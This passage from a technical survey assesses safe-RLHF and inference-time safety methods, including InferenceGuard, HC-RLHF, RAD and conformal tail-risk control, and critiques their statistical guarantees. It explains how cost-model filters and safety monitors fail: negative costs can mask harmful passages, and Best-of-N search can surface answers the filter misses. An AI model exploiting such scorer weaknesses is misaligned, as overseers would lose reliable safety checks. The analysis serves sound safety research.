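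As with Sauté RL, the proof of almost-sure safety requires an infinite penalty. The program uses a finite penalty and a limited number of continuations. If no continuation is within the budget after the last retry, the program continues anyway. Ji and colleagues tested it on Alpaca-7B and on Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. The table gives results with 128 continuations.

| Base model | Method | Mean cost | Within budget | Reward |
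|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | None | 1.33 | 29.5% | 6.15 |
| Alpaca | Search, fixed weight on cost | −1.02 | 50.2% | 6.58 |
| Alpaca | Search, remaining budget | 0.64 | 58.9% | 8.29 |
| Alpaca | InferenceGuard with critic | −1.01 | 91.0% | 6.81 |
| Beaver | None | −2.89 | 75.9% | 5.83 |
| Beaver | Search, fixed weight on cost | −4.21 | 87.4% | 8.63 |
| Beaver | Search, remaining budget | −2.94 | 97.4% | 10.31 |
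| Beaver | InferenceGuard with critic | −2.94 | 100% | 10.27 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that all the Lagrangian baselines fail the safety constraint, but they judge this by the share of answers within the budget. By mean cost, the fixed-weight search matches InferenceGuard on Alpaca and does better on Beaver. Its weight stayed at 5 throughout, so it was not a true Lagrangian method.

The two versions of the search allow a closer comparison of definitions. Using the remaining budget instead of a fixed weight raised reward and the share of answers within the budget on both models. On Alpaca, most of the further gain in safety came from InferenceGuard's retries, since the version without a critic already kept 88.1 per cent of answers within the budget.

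On Alpaca, 9 per cent of answers still broke the limit that was meant to hold almost surely. On Beaver, no answers broke it. That result is stronger, but if it covers all 3,400 test prompts in the dataset, the true rate of violations could still be nearly 0.1 per cent.

Negative costs also undermine the proof, which assumes that a budget can only shrink. The mean costs in the table show that the cost model gives negative scores, so harmless text can offset harm within a single answer. For example, an answer could open with harmless text that costs −20, continue with a harmful passage that costs 28, and finish with a total cost of 8, within the budget of 10.

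A method can control generation without making the safety requirement stricter. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also leaves the model unchanged, but it still trades off reward against expected cost.

### High confidence in a mean

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents HC-RLHF, a method guaranteed to have at most probability δ of returning a model whose mean cost is too high. This probability applies to the whole training procedure, so the guarantee is not a chance constraint on individual answers.

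HC-RLHF sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest with a deliberately strict limit on the mean cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation. It then runs the trained model on the reserved prompts and uses Student's t to calculate an upper confidence bound on the mean cost. If this bound is above zero, the method returns no model.

A model with a cost of +50 in 1 per cent of answers and −1 in the rest would probably pass this test. The standard deviation of the cost is 5.07, so with 4,000 reserved prompts and δ = 0.1, a typical upper limit on the mean cost is −0.49 + 1.28 × 5.07/√4,000, or −0.39. More data would make the tester more confident in the mean without ruling out the harmful answers.

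Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials on Qwen2-1.5B with δ = 0.1, and none produced a model that was unsafe by this standard. If the trials were independent, this would put the failure rate below 9.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But the trials resampled the same data, so the evidence is weaker than that.

They also trained Llama3.2-3B once at each of five limits on the mean. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but not −9 or −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. This comparison uses Safe RLHF's own criterion, but one run per limit is not enough to establish a failure rate. As printed, HC-RLHF's algorithm compares the upper confidence bound with zero regardless of the user's limit, so the guarantee holds for a negative limit only if that limit is subtracted first. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in training.

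### Limits on the tail

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the model's whole cost distribution with that of a reference model, the one that training starts from. Let Q(q) be the cost that a fraction q of answers does not exceed. Their method, RAD, requires

∫ w(q) max(Q_ref(q) − Q(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

where the weights w(q) add up to 1. Equal weights aim to lower the mean by κ, and placing all the weight on the highest costs aims to lower CVaR by κ. The limit is relative, so if the reference model has a CVaR of 80, a reduction of 10 still leaves 70.

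The formula counts reductions in cost but leaves out increases. Suppose every answer from the reference model has a cost of 0, and the trained model's answers have a cost of −11 in 95 per cent of cases and +100 in the rest. With equal weights, the left side is 0.95 × 11 = 10.45, which satisfies the constraint at κ = 10, although the mean cost has fallen by only 5.45 and the worst 5 per cent of answers are far worse. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if these increases vanish, and they expect training to remove most of them. With CVaR weights at ε = 5 per cent, this model would fail the constraint.

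They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three seeds on BeaverTails, another set of labelled answers, and compared the results with Safe RLHF under a mean cost limit of −10. The cost model classified 97 per cent of the CVaR version's answers as safe, against 93 per cent for Safe RLHF. The CVaR version had lower tail costs but a higher mean cost and lower helpfulness, so each method did better on the cost measure it targets. The equal-weight version gave safe answers 92 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds. Since the two RAD versions differ only in their weights, this suggests that weighting the tail helped.

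The difference was smaller when an independent judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared the two methods' answers on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts. It judged the CVaR version's answer less harmful in 28.6 per cent of cases and Safe RLHF's in 24.9 per cent, with standard deviations of about 7 points across seeds.

Other researchers use CVaR as an objective. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) train a model to raise the mean reward of its worst answers. Neither sets a budget, so a tester has no limit for deciding whether the trained model passes or fails.

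A chance constraint can also apply to each prompt separately. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) limits how often accepted answers to a given prompt contain a hallucination (an invented fact). A 1 per cent limit over all prompts would allow one prompt in a hundred to produce a hallucination every time, which the per-prompt limit forbids.

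Testing such a limit takes many answers to the same prompt. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, 500 samples have only a 5 per cent chance of including one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a version of the model altered to make harmful answers more likely, then reweights the results to estimate the original model's rate. This technique can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

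### Scores and actual harm

Every method that relies on a cost model defines "safe" by that model's scores. The cost models of Dai and colleagues correctly classified between 84.5 and 95.6 per cent of test answers as safe or unsafe. Suppose half of a language model's answers are harmful, and the cost model misclassifies 14 per cent of the harmful answers and 14 per cent of the harmless ones. A filter that accepts only answers the cost model scores at zero or below then satisfies its limit with probability one, but 14 per cent of the answers it accepts are harmful.

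Peng and colleagues' results show how much the choice of judge matters. On Alpaca-7B, the cost model rated Safe RLHF as safer than SACPO, but GPT-4 rated it as less safe. Safe RLHF trains against a cost model's scores, so a similar model may overrate its safety. The GPT-4 evaluation also used mostly different prompts, which may have contributed to the reversal. RePO ranked first with both judges, but its share of safe answers was 96.1 per cent with one and 72.0 per cent with the other.

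Searching through many answers makes scoring errors more dangerous. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that generate several answers, discard those that a learned filter rejects, and return the one with the highest reward. If 100 of the candidates are harmful and the filter has a 2 per cent chance of missing each one, at least one gets through 87 per cent of the time. On a dangerous request, that answer may also score highest for helpfulness, in which case the system would return it.

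Errors in the scores also affect the weight λ during training. Suppose the budget allows 5 per cent harmful answers, the true rate is 8 per cent and the scorer's estimate is 4 per cent. A Lagrangian method would then lower λ when it should raise it. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) corrects the scores using a few hundred labelled training answers.

It also fixes a problem in GRPO, a common training algorithm that divides differences in score between answers to the same prompt by the standard deviation of those scores. If the answers are equally helpful, their scores differ only by λ times the difference in their costs. The standard deviation is then also proportional to λ, so the division cancels λ out. With both corrections, harm on new prompts fell from 8.9 per cent under standard GRPO to 4.8 per cent, and it fell in every seed. Because the baseline was standard GRPO, this result does not compare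 definitions of safe.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) limits the VaR or CVaR of human toxicity scores. A program scores the answers and rejects those above a threshold, which the method chooses to stay within that limit. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the threshold over time, in case the worst answers become more toxic. To save money, the tests in both papers used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human judges and a deliberately biased version of it as the scorer. The tests therefore show how well the methods correct one program's scores to match another's.
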